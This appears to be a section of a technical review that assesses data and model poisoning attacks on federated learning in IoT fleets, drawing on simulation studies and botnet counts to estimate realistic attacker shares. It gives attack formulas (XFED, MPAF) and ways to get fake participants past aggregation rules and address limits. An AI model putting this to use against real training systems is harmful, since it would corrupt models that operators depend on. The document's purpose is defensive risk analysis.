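The table compares the experiments in this section with one from *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (2023), which poisons intrusion detectors trained on an industrial IoT dataset and finds that the attacks can severely reduce accuracy. The last column converts each compromised share into a number of participants in a fleet of 10,000.

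| Study | Participants | Source of the data | Hostile participants | Compromised share | Same share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, main results | 100 | Traffic of one weather station model | 20–25 | 20–25% | 2,000–2,500 |
| Rey and colleagues | 8 | Traffic of nine devices | 1–3 | 12.5–37.5% | 1,250–3,750 |
| Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues | 12–18 | Internal events on three spectrum sensors | 1–6 | 8–33% | 800–3,300 |
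| *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* | 100 | Traffic in an industrial IoT dataset | 3–15 | 3–15% | 300–1,500 |
| Soomro and colleagues | 20 | Traffic of nine devices | 2–10 | 10–50% | 1,000–5,000 |
| Al-Masri, small federation | 10 | Images | 1–4 | 10–40% | 1,000–4,000 |
| Al-Masri, larger federation | 50 | Images | 15 | 30% | 3,000 |

In Nguyen and colleagues' work, a hostile participant is a gateway with a compromised device behind it. In every other row, the participant itself misbehaves.

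In the 2023 study, the hostile share can vary greatly depending on whether it is measured among all participants or only those contributing to an update. The study enrols 100 participants but lets only 3 to 20 honest ones contribute to an update, along with 3, 7 or 15 hostile ones. Three hostile participants alongside 20 honest ones supply 13% of the updates, while 15 alongside three would supply 83%. Attackers who make up 15% of all participants could reach that majority only if the server selected them far more often than random selection would.

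The experimenters chose all these shares in advance. Their results can show how an attack works and which aggregation rule works best against it at a given share, but not how likely an attacker is to reach that share. Small experiments also leave out the lowest shares, at which an attack might require few resources.

The rankings also need some caution, because developers can choose attacks and data that suit their method, even without meaning to. Soomro and colleagues and Al-Masri each found that their own defence did best overall, and Nguyen and colleagues found that their own attack defeated the defences they tried. Al-Masri reduced this risk by giving MultiKrum the true number of attackers, which FedTether does not need, and by using the same settings for FedTether throughout. Rey and colleagues and Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues had no new aggregation rule to promote, and neither team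 found one that was reliable against every attack. The two teams share members, so their findings are not fully independent.

Two findings are more trustworthy because separate groups found them in different data. The first is that a few very large false updates ruin plain averaging. The second is that plain averaging often beats the median or the trimmed mean when false updates are normal in size and the honest data are uneven.

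These studies all simulated the participants by replaying recorded data, rather than training the federated model on IoT devices. In most of the experiments, every participant delivered an update in every round. Real sensors can miss deadlines, and when honest ones do, the attackers' share of the updates rises. If half of the honest participants dropped out, one attacker among eight participants would supply 22% of the updates that arrive instead of 12.5%. Three attackers among eight would supply 55%, enough to control the median.

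## Simulations at the scale of deployed systems

In the IoT experiments above, attackers controlled between 3% and 50% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could reach such shares in a large deployed system, and that researchers have therefore exaggerated the danger of untargeted poisoning. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard. They know deployed systems well, but their employer has an interest in whether poisoning is seen as a serious risk.

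### Shares of 0.1% and 0.01%

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker who controlled 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's operating system. They derived these limits from surveys and an expert discussion at a Google workshop.

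They support the limits with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent access to infected phones, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware software and pay skilled engineers to keep up with a training program that changes often. People with that much access could earn money more directly from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a share above 10%, but would probably control the server too and not need to poison updates. The argument depends on the operator keeping out fake participants.

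The table converts the shares into numbers of devices.

| Fleet | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 participants | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| 10,000 motor sensors | 1 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 34,000 participants | 3.4 | 34 | 340 | 6,800 |
| 1 billion phones | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 200 million |

At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The same share of the motor fleet is one sensor. If the operator lets buyers enrol their own devices, an attacker could have ten sensors, or 0.1% of the fleet, for $250. Cost limits how many devices an attacker can hold, but that number is a tiny percentage of the fleet only when the fleet is very large.

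### Plain averaging with very few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three federations. The first used FEMNIST, a dataset of characters handwritten by 3,400 people. The researchers split each person's characters into ten parts to obtain 34,000 participants with about 20 images each. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 1,000 participants and the shopping records in the Purchase dataset among 5,000. The server selected 50 participants per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two.

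Data poisoners flipped the labels of their training data. Model poisoners trained the model to make more errors instead of fewer and, under plain averaging, multiplied the resulting update by an enormous number such as $10^{20}$. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

| Dataset | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% compromised | Model poisoning, 0.01% compromised |
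|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is "highly robust" at realistic shares of compromised devices. That description fits their data poisoning results but not their model poisoning result on FEMNIST, where the share of misread characters rose from 16.6% to 26.6%, a 60% increase in mistakes. They also argue that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a deployed system. Their results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, without explaining the discrepancy.

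How they measured accuracy matters even more. Each figure is the model's highest accuracy in any round, which can be much higher than its final accuracy. By the sampling formula given earlier, about one FEMNIST round in 200 includes an attacker when the compromised share is 0.01%. Over 500 rounds, the server would select an attacker two or three times on average, and the probability that it never selects one is only 8%. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that one such selection prevents any further learning under plain averaging. The highest accuracy therefore mostly reflects how far training had progressed before the server first selected an attacker, and the final model would usually be useless.

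An operator could recover by keeping copies of earlier models, but would need test data to tell which copy is best. A simple check on update size would reject an update $10^{20}$ times too large. With either precaution, the operator would no longer be relying on averaging alone.

The smallest shares of compromised participants are also impossible in two of the three simulations, since 0.01% is a tenth of a participant on CIFAR-10 and half a participant on Purchase. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. One compromised device among 1,000 is a share of 0.1%. The server would select that device in about 25 of 1,000 rounds, and the first selection would come around round 40 on average.

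### Cheap limits on updates

The evidence for robust aggregation is stronger. With norm bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were compromised. The attackers knew which rule the server used. For model poisoning, they tried false updates of different sizes and sent the most damaging one that would get past the rule.

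Random selection of participants explains much of this. When attackers make up 1% of devices, most rounds with 50 participants include no attacker, and only 1.4% include three or more. A rule that can handle a few false updates therefore rarely comes close to its limit.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether a slow attack would eventually succeed. They ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants compromised and used the strongest model poisoning attack against each rule. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean showed no harm, while norm bounding lost less than 5 points. When 10% of participants were compromised, however, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding did.

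Norm bounding also requires much less computation on the server. Large systems can reach 5,000 participants in a round. At that size, MultiKrum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, whereas norm bounding measures the lengths of 5,000 updates.

Some other rules lose too much accuracy to be useful. On CIFAR-10 without any attacker, plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. A majority vote on the sign of each change reached 35.1%, which is a problem for operators of slow radio links, where sending only signs would save the most time.

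The simulations assume that dropouts affect honest and compromised participants equally, which is doubtful for sensors because a model poisoner can always meet the deadline for sending updates. If only a fifth of honest sensors meet it, a compromised share of 0.1% of participants becomes about 0.5% of the updates that arrive. Norm bounding should still be effective at these low shares.

### Limiting how much data a participant can use

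A data poisoner can produce a larger false update by training on more data. An honest FEMNIST participant with 20 images takes 10 training steps per round, using batches of 10 and five passes through the data. With the same settings, a compromised participant with 20,000 mislabelled images takes 10,000 steps, and its model ends up much further from the starting model. The data poisoning attacks on plain averaging used 20,000 to 50,000 samples per compromised participant.

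Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend capping the data that each participant may use. They consider 100 times the honest average the most an attacker could realistically supply. Within this limit, data poisoning had a negligible effect on every robust rule at realistic shares of compromised participants. Under plain averaging, the effect depended on the dataset. They report negligible losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 even with 1,000 times the average amount of data and 1% of participants compromised. This is hard to reconcile with their other FEMNIST results, in which the attack with 20,000 images, about 1,000 times the average, lowered accuracy by at least 2 points with 0.1% of participants compromised.

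A cap on the number of samples each device trains on works against a data poisoner because the attacker does not control the training software, which can enforce the cap, but a model poisoner can ignore it. On a microcontroller with room for only 700 samples, the hardware already imposes a cap.

A gateway could cap each sensor's traffic separately, so that one compromised camera could not flood the training data. However, a cap of 100 times the average would not have stopped the backdoor that Nguyen and colleagues planted from behind the gateway, because the attack needed far less extra traffic than that.

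Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 organisations that each train on data from many users, much as gateways collect readings from sensors. Data poisoning had almost no effect even under plain averaging, whether they spread the compromised users evenly or concentrated them in a few organisations. In both cases honest data greatly outweighed the false data.

### What the available software offers

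Operators also need software that includes these defences. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14 platforms in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* and listed no defence against poisoning for 11 of them. The other three, IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower, all offer Krum. FederatedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan, a more elaborate rule based on Krum.

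Six of the 14 only simulate federated learning. Operators can use the other eight for real deployments, but six of those eight list no defence, and five of those six list FedAvg as their only aggregation rule.

Deployed systems may still be protected, since an operator can add a defence. Twelve of the platforms support differential privacy, which hides individual contributions by adding noise. Such methods usually scale down large updates first, so they can work like norm bounding if the server does the scaling. But Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.9% without any attack, so an operator who switched it on might lose more accuracy than a rare attacker could take away.

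### Backdoors with unequal devices

Chen and colleagues also argue that research overstates the risk, but they focus on backdoors. In their simulator, TFLlib, participants can hold different kinds of data, slower devices can train for fewer passes, and devices with poor connections may fail to deliver their updates. The comparison case has equal devices, reliable connections and evenly distributed data, except in FEMNIST, which keeps its original division by writer.

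The simulations used FedAvg without any defence and had 100 participants, with 10 selected at random per round. Between 1 and 10 participants were hostile. The six datasets contained photographs, handwritten characters, shopping records, hospital records, news articles and film reviews. The image tests used six backdoor attacks, and the others used the four that TFLlib could apply to text and tables.

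Studies often report how well a backdoor works after the final round. Because its effectiveness can change sharply between rounds, Chen and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of training and measured how much it varied. They charted the results without stating the scores and left out their incomplete results on untargeted attacks.

In the comparison case, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. With unequal participants, the results depended much more on the data:

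- On the hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs remained consistently effective, while three others did much worse.
- On the shopping records, an attack that divides the trigger among several participants worked well at one hostile share. Ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share, so an operator would probably have noticed.
- On the photographs, news articles and film reviews, several attacks still had high success rates.

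More attackers did not always produce a stronger backdoor. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks are brittle under realistic conditions. Chance may also contribute, because with only 100 participants the backdoor's strength can depend heavily on which ones are hostile and when the server selects them.

The results from Chen and colleagues therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues reached for untargeted attacks. Backdoors become less reliable under these conditions, but some still work with FedAvg. The two teams also disagree about what is realistic. The smallest share Chen's team tested, 1%, is 100 times the limit Shejwalkar's team proposes for model poisoning.

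### Two calculations about random selection

Chen and colleagues use two probability examples to show that random selection makes many published attacks unrealistic. Both assume that the server selects 10 of 100 participants per round.

In the first example, the probability that an attack continues for five rounds in a row is given as $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. This is the probability that the server selects one particular device five times running, but an attacker with several devices needs only one of them to be selected each time. With 10 hostile devices, the probability that the server selects at least one in a given round is 67%, and the probability that it does so in all of five given rounds is 13%. Over the 500 rounds of training used for text and tables, a run of five such rounds is almost certain.

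The conclusion holds when the attacker controls a very small share of a large fleet. If 10 of 10,000 sensors are compromised and 100 are selected per round, the probability that at least one compromised sensor is selected in each of five given rounds is about 0.0008%.

In their other example, they calculate that an attacker must control 71 participants to have a 99% chance that at least four of the 10 selected are hostile. The correct number is 69, because the server cannot select the same participant twice in one round, but the difference hardly changes the point.

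The requirement is much stricter than most attackers need. One hostile participant can control a plain average, and with 36 compromised participants, the server would have a 99% chance of selecting at least one. An attacker with 10 hostile participants could also wait for a favourable round, since the server would select four or more of them in about four rounds out of 500.

### Attackers who never communicate

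Many published attacks require compromised devices to exchange information in each round, which makes the attacks harder to carry out because a firewall might detect the traffic. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each device works alone. Malware would install the same program on every device, so the devices would push the shared model in a similar direction without exchanging messages.

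Each compromised device first trains honestly and obtains a result $\phi^b$. It then sends

$$\phi^m = \phi^b - \mu\,\frac{\phi^b}{\lVert \phi^b \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \lVert \mathrm{med} + \lambda\,\mathrm{mad} \rVert.$$

The fraction gives the direction, and $\mu$ sets how far the false result moves from the honest one. The device uses the shared model's changes between rounds to estimate a safe distance. For each parameter, $\mathrm{med}$ is the median change and $\mathrm{mad}$ is the median absolute difference between those changes and $\mathrm{med}$. Mouri and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4. If a model had a single parameter that changed by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in five rounds, $\mathrm{med}$ would be 1.0, $\mathrm{mad}$ would be 0.1 and $\mu$ would be 1.4.

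When 20% of participants were hostile, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by 81 percentage points under plain averaging. Accuracy fell by 15 points with the trimmed mean, about 12 with either the median or MultiKrum, and 7 with FLTrust, in which the server compares each update with one computed from its own trusted data. The attack defeated five other defences when only 5% of participants were hostile.

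Mouri and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that FedAvg alone protects real systems. However, their main tests covered shares from 1% to 30%, so their results do not contradict those at 0.1% or 0.01%. They also did not test simple norm bounding, the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend for its low overhead.

With this attack, an attacker no longer needs a server that coordinates the devices during training, but still has to break into each device, find the training program and alter what it sends. Mouri and colleagues point to existing phone malware that spreads widely and hides well. Such malware makes the attack plausible, but it doesn't show what share of a federation an attacker could reach.

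Another simulation had 50,000 participants, with 500 selected per round. The paper's attack again did more damage than the alternatives in almost every case except against FLTrust. This agrees with the theoretical result that enlarging a fleet gives no protection if the compromised share stays the same.

Running the attack on sensors could be harder than these simulations suggest. A sensor that takes part in one round out of 100 receives the shared model only in those rounds, so each change it measures would cover about 100 rounds. It might then set $\mu$ too high and become easier to detect. Storing ten copies of a 94 kB model would also nearly fill 1 MB of flash storage. Compromised sensors could avoid the first problem by sharing the models they receive, but the attack would then require coordination again.

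Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust for operators who can collect trusted data, but the data must be representative. As they increased one class's share of the trusted data for a shopping dataset, accuracy fell from 74% to 62%. An operator of motor sensors would need recordings of many kinds of failure, which are the hardest to obtain.

### Failures that overall accuracy does not reveal

Untargeted attacks are the easiest to measure by overall accuracy. If a targeted attack makes the motor model fail on one make of pump that accounts for 0.1% of recordings, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. This effect would be negligible by the standard of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

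In *SoK*, a systematic review and benchmark, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a backdoor that exploits rare inputs. The attacker trains the model on unusual examples with the wrong labels. For a model that reads modern handwritten digits, these could be digits from historical documents. Honest participants have few or no such examples, so their updates do little to correct the mistake. The attacker can also keep the update small enough to pass norm bounding.

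Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, partly because these affect all users. Their reassuring results do not extend to backdoors. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best available defences, although it has no effect as an untargeted attack.

The benchmark also suggests that a defence may not work equally well on new data. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training methods and two ways of distributing the data, making 2,040 combinations. On handwritten digits, the most damaging model poisoning attacks included small shifts that stay within the normal spread of honest updates. On photographs, they included random noise and reversed updates. Because the strongest attacks differed between the two image datasets, neither dataset is a reliable guide to vibration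 or temperature data.

According to the review's summary, ten of the 17 defences also assume that all participants draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true of sensors. Unlike in a large fleet, every participant in the benchmark trained in every round, so the benchmark lacked the random selection that Shejwalkar and colleagues credit for much of the protection in their simulations.

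### Phones and photographs in place of sensors

These simulations mostly used images, text, and shopping or hospital records. The closest to IoT data was one of Mouri and colleagues' six datasets, which contains motion-sensor readings from phones, recorded during their owners' activities. All four teams trained classifiers on labelled examples, but many IoT operators need anomaly detectors instead because they have few recordings of failures or attacks. In the spectrum-sensor experiments, corrupted data damaged anomaly detectors more than classifiers, so results for classifiers may understate the danger.

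Every team assumed the share of compromised devices, and none counted them in a real fleet. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their share on the difficulty of controlling large numbers of Android phones, which Google scans for malware and can check for tampering. Many cheap sensors lack comparable protection, and thousands of them may run identical software with the same flaw. Chen and colleagues chose 1% to 10% as a plausible range, and Mouri and colleagues used 20% by default.

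## How many devices an attacker could hold: evidence from compromised fleets

Shejwalkar and colleagues based their limits of 0.01% and 0.1% on how hard it is to take over large numbers of Android phones. There is more direct evidence for IoT devices, because criminals have been hijacking them for ten years and investigators have counted how many were compromised. A set of hijacked devices under common control is called a botnet. Its operators typically rent it out or use it for denial-of-service attacks, in which the devices flood a website with traffic until it fails.

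### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Giant IoT botnets began in 2016 with Mirai, which mainly infected home routers and cameras, according to findings by the security firm XLab reported in The Hacker News. Mirai logged in with factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. Criminals still build on Mirai. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new botnet from August 2026 that uses its framework. Routers and cameras remain the main targets, and *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment.

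On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* gives the best official count, more than three million infected devices in total. Most were IoT devices such as video recorders, webcams and wi-fi routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, so someone who wanted to poison a model might not have to infect any devices themselves.

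The Kimwolf botnet alone had about two million devices in January 2026. It spread through residential proxies. According to the FBI, these pass a customer's internet traffic through someone else's home connection so that it appears to come from there. Many people host a proxy unknowingly because the software was hidden in a phone app or a cheap TV box. Proxy companies were supposed to stop customers from reaching other devices in the same home, but the journalist Brian Krebs reported that Kimwolf's operators found a way around the block (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

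Once inside a home network, the operators looked for devices with a factory maintenance function still switched on. This function gives anyone who can connect to it full control without a password. Benjamin Brundage, the founder of the security firm Synthient, bought several of the TV box models most common in the botnet and found the function active on virtually all of them. A guest's phone with proxy software on it could therefore expose the host's TV box and digital photo frame to infection.

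Operators of sensor fleets often rely on a private local network for protection, but the Kimwolf botnet shows that this protection can fail. The security firm Spur found residential proxies inside the networks of 318 utility companies and 166 hospitals and healthcare companies, according to KrebsOnSecurity. An attacker could have started from these proxies, but the counts are not evidence that anyone infected a meter or a medical device from there, and some of the organisations may keep such devices on separate networks.

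### Malware installed before sale

Some devices are already infected when the buyer opens the box. HUMAN Security's *BADBOX 2.0* (2025) describes a botnet of more than a million cheap consumer devices. HUMAN Security found that the malware was in the software installed at the factory, was downloaded when the device was first switched on, or came in an app the owner installed. By June 2025 the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* put the number of infected devices, including projectors, picture frames and car entertainment systems, in the millions.

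A case from autumn 2026 is clearer because investigators traced it to one company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* accuses the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong of deliberately building a backdoor into the firmware (the permanently installed software) of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. (Here, a backdoor is a hidden way to control a device remotely, not a backdoor in a model.) Videostrong sold criminals access to the boxes and loaded their programs onto them. If an owner deleted the malware, it reinstalled itself at the next restart.

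HUMAN Security had advised consumers to check for Google-certified devices, but Videostrong's devices passed Google's tests because they loaded the malicious code only after their first startup. The same malware turned up in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

Malware installed at the factory is a greater threat to a federation than malware that spreads between devices. An attacker normally has to find and break into each device, and some owners will have protected theirs by installing an update or changing a password. A manufacturer that puts malware in its firmware controls every device that runs it, including those not yet built.

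### Three million out of 20 billion

People commonly put the number of connected IoT devices in the world at around 20 billion. The four botnets of March 2026 would then make up

$$\frac{3\ \text{million}}{20\ \text{billion}} = 0.015\%$$

of the total, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. The estimate of 20 billion does not need to be exact. With 10 billion devices the share would be 0.03%, and with 40 billion it would be 0.0075%. The table gives the same calculation for the other counts.

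| Botnet | Infected devices | Share of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0, March 2025 | over 1 million | 0.005% |
| Kimwolf, January 2026 | about 2 million | 0.01% |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, March 2026 | over 3 million | 0.015% |
| XCPE, autumn 2026 | over 1.3 million | 0.007% |
| XCPE and other devices infected by its criminal customers | over 11.3 million | 0.06% |

The last row includes at least 10 million devices that Google believes Videostrong's customers had infected by other routes. The rows can't be added because the same device can belong to several botnets. XLab found Aisuru and Kimwolf on the same batch of devices, and Virus Bulletin's *The invisible warzone* describes another botnet, Lorikazz, that infects the same kinds of devices as Kimwolf by the same method.

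A row may also combine devices held by several attackers. XLab concluded that Aisuru and Kimwolf belong to the same group, but KrebsOnSecurity took XLab's findings to mean that different groups ran them. If the groups do not cooperate, each one controls a smaller share than the table shows.

Counting infected devices is difficult because investigators usually see internet addresses rather than devices. In Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, Kimwolf's two million devices appear under about 12 million addresses a week, because many internet providers regularly give a home a new address. Counting each address as a device would make the botnet look six times as large. Counts can also be too low, because several infected devices in one home can share an address. XLab also points out that people switch off their TV boxes at night, so a count taken at any one moment misses part of the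 botnet.

The compromised share can also change quickly. After someone took down Kimwolf's control servers, Brundage saw it recover from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days. Training for 1,000 rounds at one round per hour takes about six weeks, so the compromised share at the end could be very different from what an operator found before training.

Arrests and takedowns have not ended the problem. KrebsOnSecurity reported that other botnets had already copied Kimwolf's method by the time of the March 2026 action. Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May, according to KrebsOnSecurity, but the infected TV boxes and the flaws in them remained. Google's action against XCPE came about five months later.

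### Why the worldwide share says little about one fleet

The 0.015% share is an average over very different products. Malware exploits particular flaws, which devices of the same model and firmware share. An industrial federation may consist of 10,000 identical sensors, so malware that can infect one could infect them all.

Suppose the world's 20 billion devices formed 2 million federations, each with 10,000 devices of the same product model. Three million infected devices could be spread at random across all the federations, or they could all belong to a few product models with 4 million units in total, three-quarters of them infected.

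| | Spread at random | Concentrated in a few models |
|---|---|---|
| Average infected share | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Federations with no infected device | 22% | 99.98% |
| Federations with at least 0.1% infected | about 8 | 400 |
| Federations with more than half infected | 0 | 400 |

In the concentrated case, nearly every operator faces less risk than the average, but attackers control the fleets of 400 others. An aggregation rule that only compares updates can't protect those 400, because most of their updates would come from compromised devices.

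The evidence on real botnets is closer to the concentrated case. Synthient found that a few product names, such as "TV BOX" and "SMART_TV", accounted for a large part of Kimwolf's infections. It took this as a sign that the devices had arrived infected, then bought several of the models and found them running malicious proxy software.

An older case shows the same pattern in one company's network. IBTimes UK's *Scores of hacked TalkTalk routers now part of Mirai-based botnet* reports on an attack by 2,398 devices, all in the United Kingdom. More than 99% of the infected home routers that the security firm Imperva found belonged to the internet provider TalkTalk. A federation's operator needs to know what share of a provider's routers were infected, which the 99% figure does not measure. If TalkTalk had a million such routers, 2,398 would be only 0.24%.

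Synthient's scan of IPIDEA, then the largest residential proxy network, is the nearest thing to an infection rate within one network. It found that 67% of the Android devices there accepted commands without a password. Kimwolf infected such devices within minutes of their joining the network. The 67% figure is probably far too high for Android devices in general, because devices get into a proxy network by having poor security. But it shows that most of a large group of devices can be open to the same attack at once, which Shejwalkar and colleagues did not have to consider for phones.

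Synthient published 182 suspicious model names for XCPE but warned that a name alone does not prove infection, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026). Different manufacturers may sell boxes under the same generic name, and the firmware can change between production runs.

Infections also differ by country. The security company Trend AI counted about 1.47 million devices with XCPE between June and early October 2026. Most were in Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan, while Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada had between 26,000 and 42,000 each. A federation in Malaysia could therefore face a very different risk from one in Germany that uses the same kind of TV box.

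### Gateways are more exposed than small sensors

Most devices in these botnets run Linux or Android. A vibration sensor with 256 kB of memory can run neither, so malware such as Mirai or Kimwolf cannot infect it. But routers are among the most frequent targets, and they train the model in the intrusion detection system that Nguyen and colleagues attacked.

This weakens the case for training on gateways, because criminals have the most experience hijacking that type of machine. A regularly updated industrial gateway may be much safer than a home router, but the botnet counts do not include a separate figure for it.

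The counts may also miss compromised sensors. Investigators find botnets by tracing their attacks and the traffic they relay, but a battery-powered sensor on a slow radio link is useless for attacking or relaying. An attacker who changed the firmware of a thousand such sensors to send false updates would produce hardly any unusual traffic.

### What an attacker still needs to send a false update

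A botnet operator who controls a device can send poisoned model updates from it only if several other conditions are met. The device has to be enrolled in a federation, and most hijacked TV boxes presumably are not. The malware needs enough privileges to alter the training program or replace its output. If the device signs its updates with a secret key, the attacker must be able to use that key. The server also has to select the device for a training round.

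The XCPE malware runs with the privileges of the Android system, and its operators can silently install programs, run commands and take screenshots. This access might not be enough to extract a key from a security chip. But an attacker who can replace the training program may not need to extract the key, because the device will sign whatever that program produces.

Adapting malware to a particular training program takes skilled work, which is part of why Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers would control only a small share of devices. But in a fleet where all devices are the same model and run the same firmware version, the attacker only has to do this work once, because a modified program that runs on one infected device will probably run on the others.

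An attacker can poison data from behind a gateway, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, without access to the training program. Their backdoor worked with compromised devices behind 20 of 100 gateways, but not behind five or fewer. A worldwide infection rate of 0.015% is far below both levels, but the rate could be close to 100% for a product that leaves the factory infected.

A federated model could be poisoned without anyone intending it. Suppose internet providers jointly train an anomaly detector for one model of TV box, and every box has relayed strangers' traffic since its first day. The detector would learn to treat the relayed traffic as normal, because it trains on the boxes' own traffic. Honest gateways could not correct the mistake, because none has data from a clean box. Robust aggregation would not help either, since the poisoned updates would all be similar.

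### Fake participants

An attacker may not need to hijack any devices. If the server accepts anyone who runs the right software, a single computer can enrol thousands of participants that do not exist. To make up a share $\alpha$ of a federation with $N$ genuine participants, the attacker needs

$$F = \frac{\alpha N}{1 - \alpha}$$

fake ones. In a fleet of 10,000 sensors, that is 101 fakes for a share of 1% and 1,111 for a share of 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues' cost argument does not apply here, since an additional fake costs almost nothing.

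Fake participants have no data, but they don't need any. In an attack called MPAF, which Cao and Gong proposed in 2022, the attacker picks a bad model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters. In each round every selected fake sends

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ sets the size of the update. The fakes thus pull towards the same bad model in every round. The only information they need is the shared model, which the server sends them.

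Norm bounding reduces $\lambda$ to an acceptable size but leaves the direction unchanged. Its effect depends on how far training has progressed. In a model with one parameter and a limit of 1.5 per update, honest updates might average 1.0 early in training, and fake devices sending −1.5 would have to make up 40% of the devices to cancel them out. Near the end, honest sensors still disagree with one another, but their updates might average only 0.1, so about 6% would be enough to stop all progress.

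Coordination can also make fake participants detectable. FoolsGold, a defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, compares the directions of participants' updates over many rounds and gives less weight to those that are too similar. It assumes that the updates of participants with genuine, uneven data differ more from one another than those of fakes with the same goal. FoolsGold does not require the server to guess the number of attackers.

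This suits a fleet of sensors with very different surroundings. But in the earlier example, seven honest sensors in a heated hall all send the same update, and the rule would reduce their weight as if they were fakes. A single compromised participant would keep its full weight because its updates don't resemble any others. The rule also requires access to each participant's updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

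Residential proxies defeat another simple precaution, which is to accept only a few participants from each internet address. IPIDEA advertised more than 100 million home connections, and Kimwolf's operators sold unlimited use of theirs for about $1,400 a month. A customer can't change the software on those devices, but can send each fake participant's updates through a different home. Blocking known proxies would also exclude honest people who host one unknowingly. Researchers found, for example, that over 42% of the apps in LG's TV store let outsiders route traffic through the television. LG said in July 2026 that it would suspend such apps.

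### Device identity

A server can keep out fakes by admitting only devices with an identity from the factory, but the quality of these identities varies greatly. Serial numbers are weak proof because they are not secret. Each device with XCPE sent its serial number, network hardware address, model and firmware version to Videostrong's server. Anyone with that list could enrol over a million fakes using the serial numbers of real devices.

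A key shared by all devices is not much better, since an attacker who extracts it from one sensor can imitate the whole fleet. It is safer for the manufacturer to give every device its own secret key and keep a list of the matching public keys. The device proves its identity by signing a random number that the server has just sent, so an attacker cannot reuse an old reply. The attacker then needs one real device for each identity. An operator who installs all the sensors itself can refuse any key not on its own list.

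Individual keys don't protect against malware on genuine devices, and they depend on an honest manufacturer, since a company like Videostrong could generate as many valid keys as it wanted.

### Attestation and trusted hardware

Remote attestation also checks the software. A protected part of the device computes a short fingerprint of the installed program and signs it together with the server's random number. The server compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. The rest of the device must not be able to read the signing key, or malware could sign a false fingerprint.

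The check can take little time and energy, even on a small device. If computing the fingerprint takes 50 processor cycles per byte, a 64 MHz microcontroller needs about 0.8 seconds for 1 MB of program storage. At the 11 mW estimated earlier for such a board, this uses about 9 mJ, plus the energy for the signature. A typical reply has a 32-byte fingerprint and a 64-byte signature. These 96 bytes fit into one LoRaWAN message at the fast setting and two at the slowest, a tiny fraction of the messages a model update needs.

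The approved software may itself be vulnerable or contain a backdoor. The TV boxes with the open maintenance function were running the software their manufacturers had shipped, so they would have passed the check until Kimwolf infected them. With XCPE, the backdoor was part of the official firmware, so the approved fingerprint would have included it.

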